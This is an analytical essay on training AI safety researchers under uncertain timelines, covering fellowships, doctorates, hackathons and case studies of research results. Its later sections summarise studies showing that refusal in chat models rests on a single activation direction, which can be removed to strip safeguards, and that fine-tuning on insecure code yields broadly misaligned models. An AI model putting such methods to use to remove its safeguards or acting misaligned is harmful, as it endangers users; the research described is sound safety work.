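Ord returned to the subject in *Broad Timelines*, the Forethought essay with his forecast of 2038. He thinks that arguing over whether timelines are short or long is a mistake for most people. Well-informed experts have disagreed for years, and anyone who adopts a narrow range of dates has to assume almost all experts outside it are wrong. Individual experts' forecasts are also broad. When Ord wrote in the spring, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance that it would have done so by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Kokotajlo has since moved towards earlier dates.

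Ord's example of a slow project is a book, which he says takes about five years to write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. After *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he thought there was too little time to write another, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, he guesses that it will still be their best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the second best.

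The discount is much larger on the graduate's forecast. With a three-year median and the same chance every year, a five-year project keeps only 31% of its value, so it would have to be more than three times as good as an alternative that paid off at once. Ord also concedes that work done now is worth more because the field is still neglected, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance of being too late.

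He strongly recommends that governments, civil society and academics do more to prepare for an early arrival of advanced AI. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging against it and are in effect betting on it. He sees many more appeals for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones.

He also warns that someone who arrives late would find a different world. Nobody had built a large language model nine years before he wrote. Nine years from now, other companies may lead the industry, China may be ahead in chips, and people who warned of imminent danger may have lost credibility. This nearsightedness affects what an apprentice should study as well as whether she should train, though mathematics and good experimental habits would probably still be useful in 2035.

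### A portfolio of work

If the field as a whole has broad timelines, it can include both people doing sprint research and people in long apprenticeships. Ord wants funders and career advisers to think about the mix in these terms. Cotton-Barratt had already suggested separate efforts for early and late AI instead of a single strategy for both.

Diminishing returns alone don't justify such a mix. Suppose the early and late deadlines are equally likely. The people now in the field can do 300 person-years before the early deadline, and those who join later will do 900 on the late problem. Under Cotton-Barratt's assumption, even if all 300 go to the early problem, one more person-year there is worth three times as much as one more on the late problem. Everyone now in the field should then do quick work and leave the late problem to later recruits.

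Long training can still be worthwhile because it multiplies later work, which is what Ord meant by growth. In the two-date example, with a weight of three on the early case, training breaks even if it makes an apprentice about 1.6 times as productive, so one who would end up twice as productive should still train. Research with many serial steps may also have to start early.

People also differ in how much work they would give up to train. An established researcher who produces five units a year loses five for every year he spends retraining, while the graduate loses at most one. She also has a longer career in which to use what she learns. Delaney therefore wants people at leading AI developers and in key government posts to concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on the forecast. Skill and fit also affect the choice. With a three-year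 median, someone whose output would triple after a doctorate should do one, while someone whose output would rise by half should start on projects now.

One objection to the portfolio approach is that nobody decides what share of new alignment researchers will take doctorates, as an investor decides what share of a portfolio to hold in bonds. Funders, fellowship directors and doctoral supervisors each control part of the field, and each should adjust to what the others are doing, but they may not know what that is. Hundreds of graduates may read the same forecast in the same week and all make the same choice, even if the field would do better with a mixture.

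Individual decisions can produce some of the mixture without a central plan, because people with the same forecast have different values of k. But a beginner can only guess her k before she has trained. The right break-even also depends on how many others have chosen each path, and nobody seems to have counted them. Delaney suggests analysing how much effort is going towards different timelines, and Ord admits that his suspicion about the field's bets is hard to check without seeing the whole portfolio.

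Without a count, people have to guess whether the field leans toward preparing for early or late AI, and their guesses have changed. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought fear of looking foolish probably kept people from preparing for early AI, since in most futures twenty years of such work would look like a waste. Ord now worries that too little work is aimed at later dates. Both may have been right when they wrote. A large funder could find out by asking its grantees when they expect their work to be useful, and could then direct its next grants to work aimed at the least-covered periods.

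## How long it takes to train an alignment researcher

In the break-even calculation, the sprinter trained for three months and the apprentice for four years. Both figures were made up, and the real ones depend on what a person is training for. Most people can learn to run experiments for another researcher much sooner than they can learn to choose experiments worth running.

### Contributors and leads

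Kidd built the second part of his 2023 memo on this difference. He thought research contributors were relatively easy to train or hire. ARENA and MLAB, two bootcamps in practical machine learning, could run at scale, and others could copy them, because they needed machine learning tutors, who are far easier to find than alignment researchers. Contributors also don't have to share a lead's values as closely, which widens the pool. He therefore saw leads as the main shortage. He called contributors a serial bottleneck and leads a parallel one, which probably means that a shortage of contributors slows each project, while a shortage of leads limits how many projects the field can run at once.

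His examples came from organisations he knew. Redwood Research had shrunk, partly because it couldn't train or hire more research managers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had frozen hiring for a long time, then took on five people as soon as a researcher named Vivek joined. Few new alignment organisations had appeared despite enormous interest. These anecdotes can't show that research leads were scarcer than money or good ideas. Managing researchers is also a somewhat different skill from choosing their questions.

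Kidd's explanation of why leads matter is more convincing. Alignment researchers have fewer clear signs of whether they are right than researchers in most sciences, so someone has to keep checking whether a project is still relevant to a real danger, which can change when a new kind of AI appears. Much of the work that is ready to delegate could also make AI more capable, and someone has to decide whether it is worth doing anyway.

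Kidd thought the fastest way to produce leads was to give newcomers a good mentor and a cohort of other learners. Mentors respond quickly, help people avoid predictable mistakes, and know a lot that they have never written down. Kidd wanted newcomers to absorb a mentor's picture of the problem without deferring to it, and he noted that MATS fellows had usefully criticised their own mentors' theories. Within a cohort, one person can propose a plan while another looks for flaws in it, or a theorist can work with an experimenter and someone who explains things well. Kidd helps run a programme based on this idea, so he is not neutral about it.

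### How a fellowship compresses an apprenticeship

That programme, MATS, selects people who already have part of the training. About 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026, according to an analysis of selection at MATS (2026), and went through three stages of review. A cohort has roughly 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so about one applicant in eighteen could have got in. Of the early alumni who answered a 2024 survey, 60% had a master's degree or a doctorate.

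Each fellow then works under a mentor, often meeting weekly. A beginner working alone might spend months finding an unanswered question she can make progress on, but a mentor can shorten this to a few days. Fellows also get a research manager, a staff member who helps keep the project moving.

The programme takes care of nearly everything else. For the twelve weeks of summer 2026, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and travel. One former fellow was amazed to be able to work for two months without thinking about food or logistics. Another complained that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk had taken quite a bit of time from research.

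About three-quarters of MATS fellows stay on for a funded extension of six to twelve months, so for most people the three-month fellowship lasts nine to fifteen months. The autumn 2026 cohort has only ten weeks before the extension, as MATS moves to three programmes a year, but losing two weeks makes little difference to the total for someone who stays another year. If the graduate started a twelve-week programme in March 2027 and took the extension, she would finish between December 2027 and June 2028.

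This is still much less mentoring than a good doctorate provides. A fellow who meets their mentor weekly has about twelve meetings in the main programme, and perhaps 40 to 65 in all if they continue through the extension. A doctoral student who sees her supervisor every week for five years has well over 200. The fellowship saves time mostly by picking people who are already partly trained, giving them a question and removing distractions.

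The cohort seems to matter as much as Kidd expected. In the 2024 survey, 82% of respondents said their peers were the most valuable part of the programme or added a significant portion of its value, and 72% said this of their mentors. MATS found that the less helpful mentors generally had very little time or less mentoring experience. One machine learning engineer, however, thought that staying in an ordinary job would probably have improved their engineering skills more than the programme did, because the technical problems there were harder.

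### What happened to the alumni

The same survey covered people from the first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were working or interning in alignment or AI control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. Just over half had got past the first round of interviews for a job since the programme, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer.

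Only 72 of about 157 alumni (46%) replied in time for the published statistics. The share of all alumni working on alignment could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were, to 90%, if all of them were. People who had left the field probably had less reason to answer. Two alumni who replied later were working on making AI more capable, compared with only one of the 72.

People may also do independent research because they can't find a job. One respondent had applied for safety positions for years, found short-term grants too stressful, and was starting to doubt that they would make much difference.

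More recent figures look similar. In advertising its summer 2026 programme, MATS said that 446 fellows had taken part over four years, that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10% had co-founded an AI safety start-up. It didn't explain how it arrived at these figures. A further survey in 2025 drew 123 replies. An analysis of where MATS alumni go describes these respondents as heavily skewed towards the engaged and successful, and treats their accounts of what the programme did for them as opinions, not a controlled estimate.

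A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows what the fellows would have done otherwise. Someone who can beat seventeen other applicants might well have found a job in AI safety without the fellowship. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* looks at 17 programmes and finds that none has published data on any comparison group, such as rejected applicants. Only two give the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Yet every programme scores its applicants numerically, rejects most of them and has their contact details, so each could compare the people it barely accepted with those it barely turned down.

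MATS can now more easily compare the applicants it barely admitted with those it narrowly rejected. Until 2026 each research stream reviewed its own applicants, so there was no common ranking, but the summer 2026 cohort went through a central review. MATS could trace the sixty lowest-ranked people it admitted and the sixty highest-ranked people it rejected. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second worked in AI safety three years later, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. With groups this small, a ten-point gap could easily be luck. Some of those rejected would have joined other fellowships, so the comparison would show how much better MATS is than the next best option.

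Even a good comparison of jobs wouldn't show how many alumni had become leads, since contributors work in AI safety too. The share who have founded something is closer to what Kidd wanted. About 45 people, ten per cent of the 446, have done so, which suggests that new organisations form more easily now than when he wrote his memo.

But founders may arrive with most of the preparation they need. Marius Hobbhahn read about the dangers of superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015. He studied cognitive science and computer science, took a master's degree in machine learning, and began a doctorate to prepare for safety work. He paused the doctorate to join MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. He says that Apollo almost certainly wouldn't exist without the fellowship. That is believable, but he had been preparing for about seven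 years before he joined.

### How researchers acquire taste

Researchers who have written about research taste mostly agree on why it takes so long to learn. Neel Nanda, in *My research process* (2025), compares a newcomer's intuition to an untrained neural network that needs many varied examples. A researcher can find out within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, but may need months or years to find out whether a whole project was a good idea. Nanda therefore expects people to get better at designing experiments much faster than at choosing problems, and tells them not to blame themselves for the slower progress.

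Chris Olah also argues in *Research Taste Exercises* that testing an idea often takes months, so researchers get only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year. *A model of research skill*, whose author interviewed people who had done good research, suggests that the feedback is also worse than in programming or start-ups.

Mentors help because they can judge an idea before anyone has tested it. Someone who finishes two projects a year and learns only from how they turn out will have ten results after five years, while a mentor who comments on one new idea a week will have given twelve judgments by the end of a twelve-week fellowship. Nanda calls mentors perhaps the biggest accelerator. He advises researchers to predict a mentor's answer, and the reason for it, before asking which of two experiments to run. If they were wrong, they should find out what the mentor knew that they didn't,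 then repeat the argument in their own words and ask what they have missed. Researchers can also practice on published papers by guessing the methods and results before reading them, although failed projects seldom get published.

A mentor's verdict is a prediction, and a student who learns to reproduce it also learns the mentor's mistakes, so at some point she has to see how projects turn out. Nanda says that people generally become confident in their ideas long before their intuitions are any good, and he often mentors newcomers who are too attached to flawed ideas. Watching some of those ideas fail tends to help a lot. That takes several projects, even with an excellent mentor, and a twelve-week programme normally has room for one.

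According to Nanda, taste also transfers badly between fields, so the graduate can't count on having learned much of it from a master's project on something else. But all of this comes from experienced people describing what they have seen in themselves and their students. It explains why taste should be slow to learn, but doesn't establish how many years it takes.

### The argument for a doctorate

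In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Adam Gleave estimates that it typically takes around five years to gain the skills and experience of a research lead. He thinks a doctorate is usually the best way to spend those years, because students get a mentor, several years of funding, and enough freedom to try two or more ambitious agendas. Supervisors also have a reason to help, since universities judge them partly by how their students do.

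Gleave finds the alternatives to a doctorate weaker. Independent researchers seldom get enough of a mentor's time, and he thinks most people need at least an hour every other week. Research engineers at companies learn to run experiments faster than doctoral students do, but their managers often choose the agenda, so they get little practice choosing one. He recommends such a job for people who want to be very good contributors, and as a possible first year or two for future leads. He doesn't think most people in AI safety should take doctorates.

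He also sees a serious gap in the training. Doctoral students learn to predict whether a project will work, but few learn to judge whether it would matter for safety if it did. Unless others in their department care about alignment, students have to learn that elsewhere, for example at workshops or on an internship.

Gleave accepted that the long route looks unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years, but wrote that ten years would still leave about five to work as a lead. One reader objected that "within ten years" doesn't mean "in about ten years". The reader argued that if there is an even chance of AI arriving in the next ten years, it might come next year, so people should start research as soon as possible. Another answered that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future, and that a doctorate that made someone's research three times as good could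 be worth doing even if it halved the time they had left for research.

The earlier break-even formula can test that reply. With five years of training instead of four, and the same chance of transformative AI every year, the doctorate has to multiply the graduate's output by 1.4 to break even if the median is ten years, and by 3.0 if it is three years, as she forecasts. The 3.0 rises to about 4 if spending the same years on short projects would have doubled her output anyway, though it falls again if she does useful research during the doctorate.

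It is unclear whether a doctorate triples anyone's output. Gleave says that doctoral training instills simple habits, such as comparing a method with a baseline, repeating runs with different random seeds and reporting confidence intervals. He often finds these habits missing from the work of safety researchers who had neither a doctorate nor close mentoring. He also says that most people he has seen train under flawed supervisors became fine researchers, but he concedes that universities may have admitted people who would have done well anyway. The MATS figures have the same selection problem.

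Other readers were much less impressed with universities. One said that many doctoral programmes teach bad methods and obscure writing. Another, who had a doctorate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, guessed that students usually spend less than 1% of their time learning to develop and evaluate research programmes. If that is right, a doctorate provides much less practice in leading research than its length suggests.

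*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who left a German doctoral programme in AI safety, makes a broader case against doctorates. Students may meet their supervisor only once a week, and the supervisor may not be an expert on their topic. They have less computing power than company researchers and can't look inside the most advanced closed models. The author also warns that a doctorate is a long commitment if AI may come soon. The people who lead interpretability at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees, a description that fits Nanda and Olah, who both explain why taste is slow to learn. But the former student agrees with Gleave that people learn taste by having their own ideas, watching them fail and having better ones, which they can't do if a boss always tells them what to work on.

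Companies may therefore be able to train leads if they give junior staff enough freedom. One researcher without an undergraduate degree published papers alone, then joined OpenAI, where a manager mentored them while they spent a lot of time on directions they chose themselves, but they warn against generalising from such an unusual case. Another reader would bet that companies will train many more alignment researchers than universities do. Someone else pointed out that academics who might have supervised doctorates in AI safety keep leaving for industry.

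The graduate doesn't have to settle this now. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written in late 2024, recommends applying even if you aren't sure you want a doctorate. Applications take a few days to a few weeks, and most cost around $80 each. Many deadlines for a start the following autumn fall in mid-December, so she would have to apply almost immediately. She could then join a fellowship in the spring and decide in September, when she would know more about AI progress and her own ability. Students can also leave if timelines shorten or a better opportunity comes up, though this may upset a supervisor and make other supervisors warier of taking students interested in safety.

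If she leaves early, she could miss the part of the training she came for. Gleave advises students to begin with other people's ideas, under close supervision, and to move to their own after the first year or two. If she starts in autumn 2027, she will reach that stage between autumn 2028 and autumn 2029. On her forecast, she would then have at most about fifteen months left to practise choosing problems. By the end of that time she might be a very good contributor, but she could have become one faster on a good engineering team.

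### Recruiting when time may be short

People who recruit researchers have to guess how quickly beginners will become useful. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* (early 2025) advises student organisers to focus on graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute meaningfully within two or three years. It suggests that technically able students who would need longer might turn to AI governance, where there is less to learn before reaching the frontier. The guide also advises organisers against giving up important research to run a group. It still recommends that groups train successors, partly because timelines may turn out to be longer.

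Its main critic doubted the preference for graduate students, saying that people with little experience in AI safety have often produced some of the best work and that undergraduates will often look more promising over two years. If so, organisers should select for ability and speed of learning, and pay less attention to which degree someone is taking.

An organiser at the University of Chicago was less optimistic about speed, estimating in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that a very junior student still needs at least three years to reach an organisation that does good research. The organiser thinks a first research project with the student group can save about a year. They acknowledge that this is too slow for the *AI 2027* scenario, but think student groups have much more influence if AI takes longer than five years. They also admit to bias, because they think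 very short timelines are much less likely than most other organisers do.

*The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), by Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, is the most prominent recent argument for recruiting more people. Capacity building means bringing people into the field and helping them become useful. Bergal argues that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI risk roughly doubles her own impact. In 2023 Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. 60% named a programme the team was funding among the four biggest influences on their careers, and a quarter named a university group. This is reasonable evidence that recruitment changes what people do, though the funder was asking about its own work. The survey doesn't show how long recruits took to become good at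 the work.

One objection is that programmes may also train people who go on to make AI more powerful. Someone speaking for MATS replied that its alumni hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job, and thought that one new safety researcher might make up for a hundred new capabilities researchers. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because some safety work may also help companies build and sell more capable models. Another commenter raised that possibility but didn't claim to know how often it happens.

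The objection most relevant to training is that AI may improve faster than newcomers can learn. One commenter, who expected AI to be better than top human experts in 2028, guessed that half of the people who start working seriously on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with the best AI systems at research. The commenter would already put less effort into recruiting complete beginners. Another reader answered that most of the field's impact comes from helping people understand the situation, which requires much less research training. The commenter agreed that the worry applies much less to policy and communications.

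Bergal replied more directly that she has often seen people, including some undergraduates, do useful work less than a year after first getting involved, though she thinks short timelines count against work with high-school students. This doesn't necessarily contradict the estimate from Chicago, since somebody can do useful work long before a good research organisation would hire them. One of her examples, Max Nadeau, had three weeks to learn the material for a machine learning bootcamp before helping to teach it, and his teaching post turned into an internship at Redwood Research. But Bergal chose her examples from people she considers successful, and she doesn't say how many others took longer or gave up.

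## What short projects have produced

Bergal's examples show that some newcomers do useful work within a year. A funder considering more short projects also needs to know what a typical one produces. The best figures come from hackathons, because organisers count the submissions.

### Hackathons on AI safety

Apart Research, a non-profit that runs weekend hackathons on AI safety, reported in November 2025 that people had submitted 485 reports at 45 events. With more than 5,000 participants, that is about one report for every ten people. Hackathon teams elsewhere average a little over three members. If Apart's teams are about the same size, only about a third of participants belong to a team that submits anything. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) reports that a hackathon on AI manipulation in January 2026 drew over 500 people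 and 70 projects, a somewhat better ratio.

It is harder to say how many reports become papers. Apart has published its totals several times:

| Date | Events | Participants | Peer-reviewed papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 42 | Over 3,500 | 22 |
| November 2025 | 45 | Over 5,000 | 22 |
| Around January 2026 | 55 | Over 6,000 | 22 |

Apart credits its 22 papers to the 105 people who had been through its fellowship, and doesn't say how many of the papers began as hackathon reports. Dividing the 22 papers by the 485 reports, which gives 4.5%, therefore doesn't give a conversion rate. The count of papers also looks out of date. It was already 22 in Apart's spring 2025 funding appeal and is still 22 on its events page, although NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, accepted another of Apart's papers in between.

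Apart Research reports that one sprint, on how systems of several AI agents fail, led to 21 projects, two papers at NeurIPS workshops and two contributions to a larger review. About one project in ten became a workshop paper. However, workshops are easier to get into than the main conference, and Apart chose this event as an example of what its sprints can do.

The most promising teams go from the 48-hour hackathon to a "Studio" of four to six weeks, where they turn the idea into a research proposal, and then to a fellowship of four to six months. A hackathon idea that goes through every stage therefore takes roughly five to eight months to become a conference paper, about as long as a short fellowship with a modest extension.

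Apart says the narrowing is deliberate, because it uses the weekend mainly to find people who deserve more support. Hackathons look better when judged as recruitment. Apart counts 30 placements at more than 20 organisations, and says that METR hired one participant, an entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics, largely because of a hackathon the two organisations held together in March 2024. Like the fellowships, Apart has no comparison group. But a place in the fellowship costs about $5,000, while Apart estimates that a weekend for 300 people costs about $12,500, which would be cheap even if each event produced only one extra good researcher.

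### After the weekend

Researchers have studied what happens to hackathon projects more carefully in software than in AI safety. In *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?* (2020), Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb followed 592 projects by 1,912 people at 73 hackathons, mostly at universities, held within one month in the spring of 2018. Six months later, they checked each project's public code for changes made after the event.

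About 35% of the projects had at least one such change. By the sixth day 17% were still active, and after five months 3.55% were, which is about 21 projects. (The paper's introduction gives the last figure as about 5%.)

More than half of the teams had said they meant to continue, but that intention alone didn't predict whether they would. Projects that survived the first week were more likely to last if their teams had varied skills that matched the technologies they were using. Planning to find users or funding also helped, whereas planning to add features made no clear difference. Winning one of the few prizes at a large event was associated with more work in the first week but not with long-term survival. Teams that changed their code very often in the first six days tended to give up sooner. Nolte and his co-authors suspect these teams were polishing a prototype when they could have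 been looking for people who needed it.

A much smaller study, in *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* (2019), suggests why it matters to find somebody who will take over a project. About 70% of the members of five hackathon teams intended to continue their projects, but none did. Two projects survived because other groups took them over. One group had already been planning similar software, and the other had a product that the project would fit into.

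Two larger studies suggest that work on hackathon projects falls off quickly, but that even abandoned projects can leave code that people use. Never Work in Theory's *Do Hackathon Projects Change the World?* (2021) summarises an analysis of 11,889 student projects, in which about 85% of changes to the code came within the first month. *The Secret Life of Hackathon Code*, which covers 22,183 projects, finds that about a third of the pieces of code written at the events later turned up in other projects.

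None of this gives a failure rate for alignment hackathons, because a research note can be finished, whereas a program that nobody updates has usually been abandoned. The researcher who spent two weeks testing a lie detector might never touch his code again, and the note would still have served its purpose. As at other hackathons, a weekend's work probably lasts if a group with a longer programme wants it. If the graduate goes to a hackathon, it would help her to find out beforehand who would use her result.

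### The refusal direction

The fellowship result with the best-documented history comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found that in 13 open-source chat models, refusal of harmful requests depends on a single direction in the model's activations.

The project began in SPAR, a part-time programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, and continued in the winter 2023–24 cohort of MATS. The team published a preview, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, on 27 April 2024 and the full paper in June. NeurIPS accepted the paper for its main track that year. Counting the time in SPAR, the work took at least half a year, longer than a twelve-week fellowship would have allowed.

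Neel Nanda was the main supervisor, with help from Wes Gurnee, then at MIT. The team originally planned to find the circuit that produces refusal. They traced a rough outline of one but learned little from it, and Andy Arditi then came up with the idea about directions as a fallback, using partial results he already had. Nanda has excellent research taste, but he didn't recognise how influential the paper would be. He has since written that he didn't consider it a big deal because he thought it was standard wisdom at the time that most concepts correspond to single directions. It became the most cited MATS paper he has supervised, with more than 400 citations.

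The result also built on earlier work. Several groups had already changed language models' behaviour by adding directions to their activations, and one of the paper's authors, Nina Rimsky of Anthropic, had tried this on refusal. Soon after the preview came out, a researcher from another of those groups complained that his team had already shown the same thing. The authors denied this but agreed that they should have cited the work, and added a section on related research.

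The 2024 result was a very useful simplification, and other people took nearly two years to work out some of what it had left out. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made on safety grounds and those made because the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. Each kind has its own direction, although the safety-related ones resemble each other. Pushing a model along any of these directions has much the same effect, making it refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. But when the researchers removed directions, several components of refusal remained.

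### Surprising behaviour after fine-tuning

Two well-known results from 2025 also began with a simple, surprising observation. Both involve fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes, and the models then gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that it differs from an ordinary jailbreak because such a model may still refuse a direct harmful request. Other researchers soon got the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. They found it in three families of open models, and could produce it by training a very small set of numbers added to a model.

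People are still working out why it happens. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment is broad but uneven, so a model may answer some questions badly and others well. They could partly predict this pattern from the model's activations before fine-tuning. They also tried different training schedules but found none that taught the narrow task equally well with less general misalignment.

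Alex Cloud, Minh Le and their co-authors reported subliminal learning in 2025, when Cloud and Le were in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They told a "teacher" model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then had it produce something unrelated, such as lists of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes became obsessed with cats too, even though the numbers never mentioned them.

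*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. If that is right, students trained in other ways might not pick up the trait. But the original team found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, which it fine-tuned through a service whose workings OpenAI doesn't disclose. The critics therefore studied open models, and their explanation may not cover the OpenAI results that made the effect famous.

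Quick empirical work seems well suited to findings of this kind. Someone tries an unusual experiment, sees something nobody predicted, and publishes it before anyone can explain it. Many other people can then test the result on different models in parallel. The risk is that the first account spreads faster than the corrections, particularly if the title is memorable.

Arditi then did another fellowship, at Anthropic, where he helped develop persona vectors in 2025. These are directions that correspond to character traits, such as sycophancy, and researchers can use them to watch for changes in a model's character during training. The method is close to that of the refusal paper. SPAR, MATS and the Anthropic fellowship were all short, but together they gave him repeated practice on related questions under several experienced researchers, which is much of what a long apprenticeship is supposed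 to provide.

### Two results from long programmes

Logical induction is the best-known technical result from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Five researchers there, including Soares, published it in September 2016, after the institute had spent several years studying how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has proved or refuted. Standard probability theory is little help because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows logically from her beliefs.

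The solution treats probabilities as prices in a market for mathematical claims, where a claim pays a dollar if somebody proves it. The traders are computer programs, each looking for some pattern in the prices that it can exploit. The algorithm sets prices so that no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. The researchers proved that many other desirable properties follow from this one. For example, if a sequence of provable claims is easy to list, the algorithm learns to give those claims high probabilities even when the proofs are too long for it to have found yet.

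A hackathon team could hardly have done this, because it would have had to know which earlier definitions had failed and recognise that one condition could replace a long list of requirements. Proofs don't go out of date as the refusal result partly did, but the algorithm is far too slow to run on real problems, and it doesn't yet seem to have affected how companies build or test AI.

Sparse autoencoders have a longer and more complicated history. In the second half of the 2010s, Chris Olah and his collaborators began trying to understand the parts of image-recognition networks. One obstacle was that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. By 2022 Olah's group at Anthropic had studied a likely reason, which is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts overlap. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to separate them. In the autumn of 2023 two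 teams showed, within a few weeks of each other, that this worked fairly well on small language models. One team was at Anthropic, and the other was a small group of mostly new researchers, one of them affiliated with MATS, working with Lee Sharkey. Sharkey had helped propose the approach the year before.

Long programmes and fellowships both deserve part of the credit for this. Years of study, including Olah's, had made the question clear, and a small group could then test an answer quite quickly. Google DeepMind's later doubts are about the technique's value, which is a separate question.

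### How much the mentor matters

These cases seem to support the view that a short project with an experienced mentor differs from one that novices do alone. Everybody who produced the fellowship results worked with experienced researchers, while most hackathon teams have little more than a weekend's access to an expert. Apart's papers come from people who went on to a mentored fellowship.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mentoring, though. Fellows are also selected from a large pool of applicants and have months to work, while hackathon teams have two days. EleutherAI, a research group known for open language models, describes a similar mix of factors in its Summer of Open AI Research. The programme led to at least four workshop papers, which were the first publication for most of the participants involved. They had mentors, but some also kept working for months after the programme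 ended.

In the refusal project, Arditi thought of the main idea himself, which shows that a mentor needn't supply it. His supervisors gave him a question that mattered to other researchers and knowledge of which methods had worked on similar questions, and they could tell him whether an odd result was real. A beginner working alone could get some of this from published papers, but probably not within three months.

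Apart is well placed to separate the effect of mentoring from the effect of extra time. It could take forty teams that narrowly qualify for the Studio and randomly assign twenty to meet weekly with an experienced researcher. The other twenty would get the same amount of time and the same computing budget, but no mentor. Judges who didn't know which teams had mentors could then rate the proposals. If the mentored teams did no better, fast onboarding would be much easier to expand, because it wouldn't depend on experienced mentors, who are scarce.

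### Whether quick results draw on slow ones

All the quick results above build on earlier work, some of which was also done quickly. Some of the steering research behind the refusal paper was only months old when the project began, and part of it came from short projects. In an active research area, short projects can build on one another for quite a while.

Other things they needed took far longer. Researchers had treated concepts as directions since at least 2013, when they noticed that simple arithmetic on the numbers representing words could capture relations such as that between "king" and "queen". The experiments also required open models good enough to refuse requests, which companies had spent years learning to build. The 2026 study that corrected the quick project's refusal result relied on sparse autoencoders, a tool from a slower line of research. It found a core of components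 that all kinds of refusal share, plus others that belong to one kind and shape how the model phrases its refusal.

Very little of that slow work was alignment theory of the kind Soares or Nesov wants people to do. The refusal paper, for example, has no obvious basis in agent foundations. So the cases show that sprints depend on methods, models and concepts that took years to accumulate, but they give no reason to think that sprints would fail if theorists stopped their work. They also don't show that theory is useless, since it aims at problems that current models may not yet have.

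### Famous papers as evidence

People discuss these results because they are famous, which limits what a funder can learn from them. If each of the 446 MATS fellows accounted for even a third of a project, there were about 150 projects, and two or three celebrated papers are almost no evidence about the rest. Long programmes have the same problem. For every theory like logical induction, there may be several that researchers gave up on after five years, and nobody keeps a list of them.

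A few great successes may still justify a large programme. If most of the value comes from one project in a hundred, a funder should care less about the average hackathon report than about whether hackathons ever lead to something exceptional. To find out, the funder would need to follow a whole cohort from the start, including the projects that failed, and have experts judge the results some years later.

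Citations can't replace such a judgment, because they measure attention. The refusal paper is cited often partly because its method costs little to run and works on models that anyone can download. Critics cite it as well as admirers, and people who mainly want open models to stop refusing may cite it too. (The paper argues that its publication creates no new risk, since anyone could already remove such models' safeguards by fine-tuning.) Logical induction requires a lot of mathematics and appeals to a small field, so it would have fewer citations even if it were more important.

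### Effects on developers and governments

A better measure would be whether a result changed what a developer or government did. Apart says that Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office have used its work, and describes two cases. One is DarkBench, a test for manipulative behaviour in chatbots, which the ICLR conference placed among the top 1.8% of the papers it accepted in 2025. After it appeared, the AI Office invited Apart's then chief executive to give technical help with tests for manipulation. In the other case, Apart's researchers gave the team at Meta a critique of its tests for cybersecurity risks.

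Apart made these claims while it was asking for money. They are plausible, and getting officials to ask for help is an achievement for a small organisation. But Apart doesn't name any rule that the AI Office wrote differently as a result, or any test that Meta changed.

Some sprint work is less glamorous but still useful. METR wanted tasks for testing what AI systems can do, and arranged for Apart's participants to create hundreds of them. People can write one task without knowing much about the others, so many newcomers can work at once, and METR's staff can check the results.

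Methods can also reach a developer through its own researchers. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 using a steering vector, a method from the same family as the one in the refusal paper. People in universities, companies and short fellowships had all helped develop these methods. Their work affected what Anthropic knew about the model before releasing it, but it is much less clear that it affected the decision to release, since Anthropic released the model.

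## Whether quick projects displace deep work

The refusal paper and the other successes of short programmes would not have been worthwhile if researchers had given up something more valuable to produce them. To show displacement, a critic has to identify deep work that somebody would have done if quick work hadn't taken the resources for it. A fall in deep work's share of the field isn't enough. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts the equivalent of 604 full-time researchers in technical AI safety, about twice as many as in 2022. If, for illustration, 30 people worked on deep theory at both dates, their share would have fallen from 10% to 5% without any theorists leaving. Quick work would have displaced deep theory in this example only if there would now be more than 30 theorists without the quick work.

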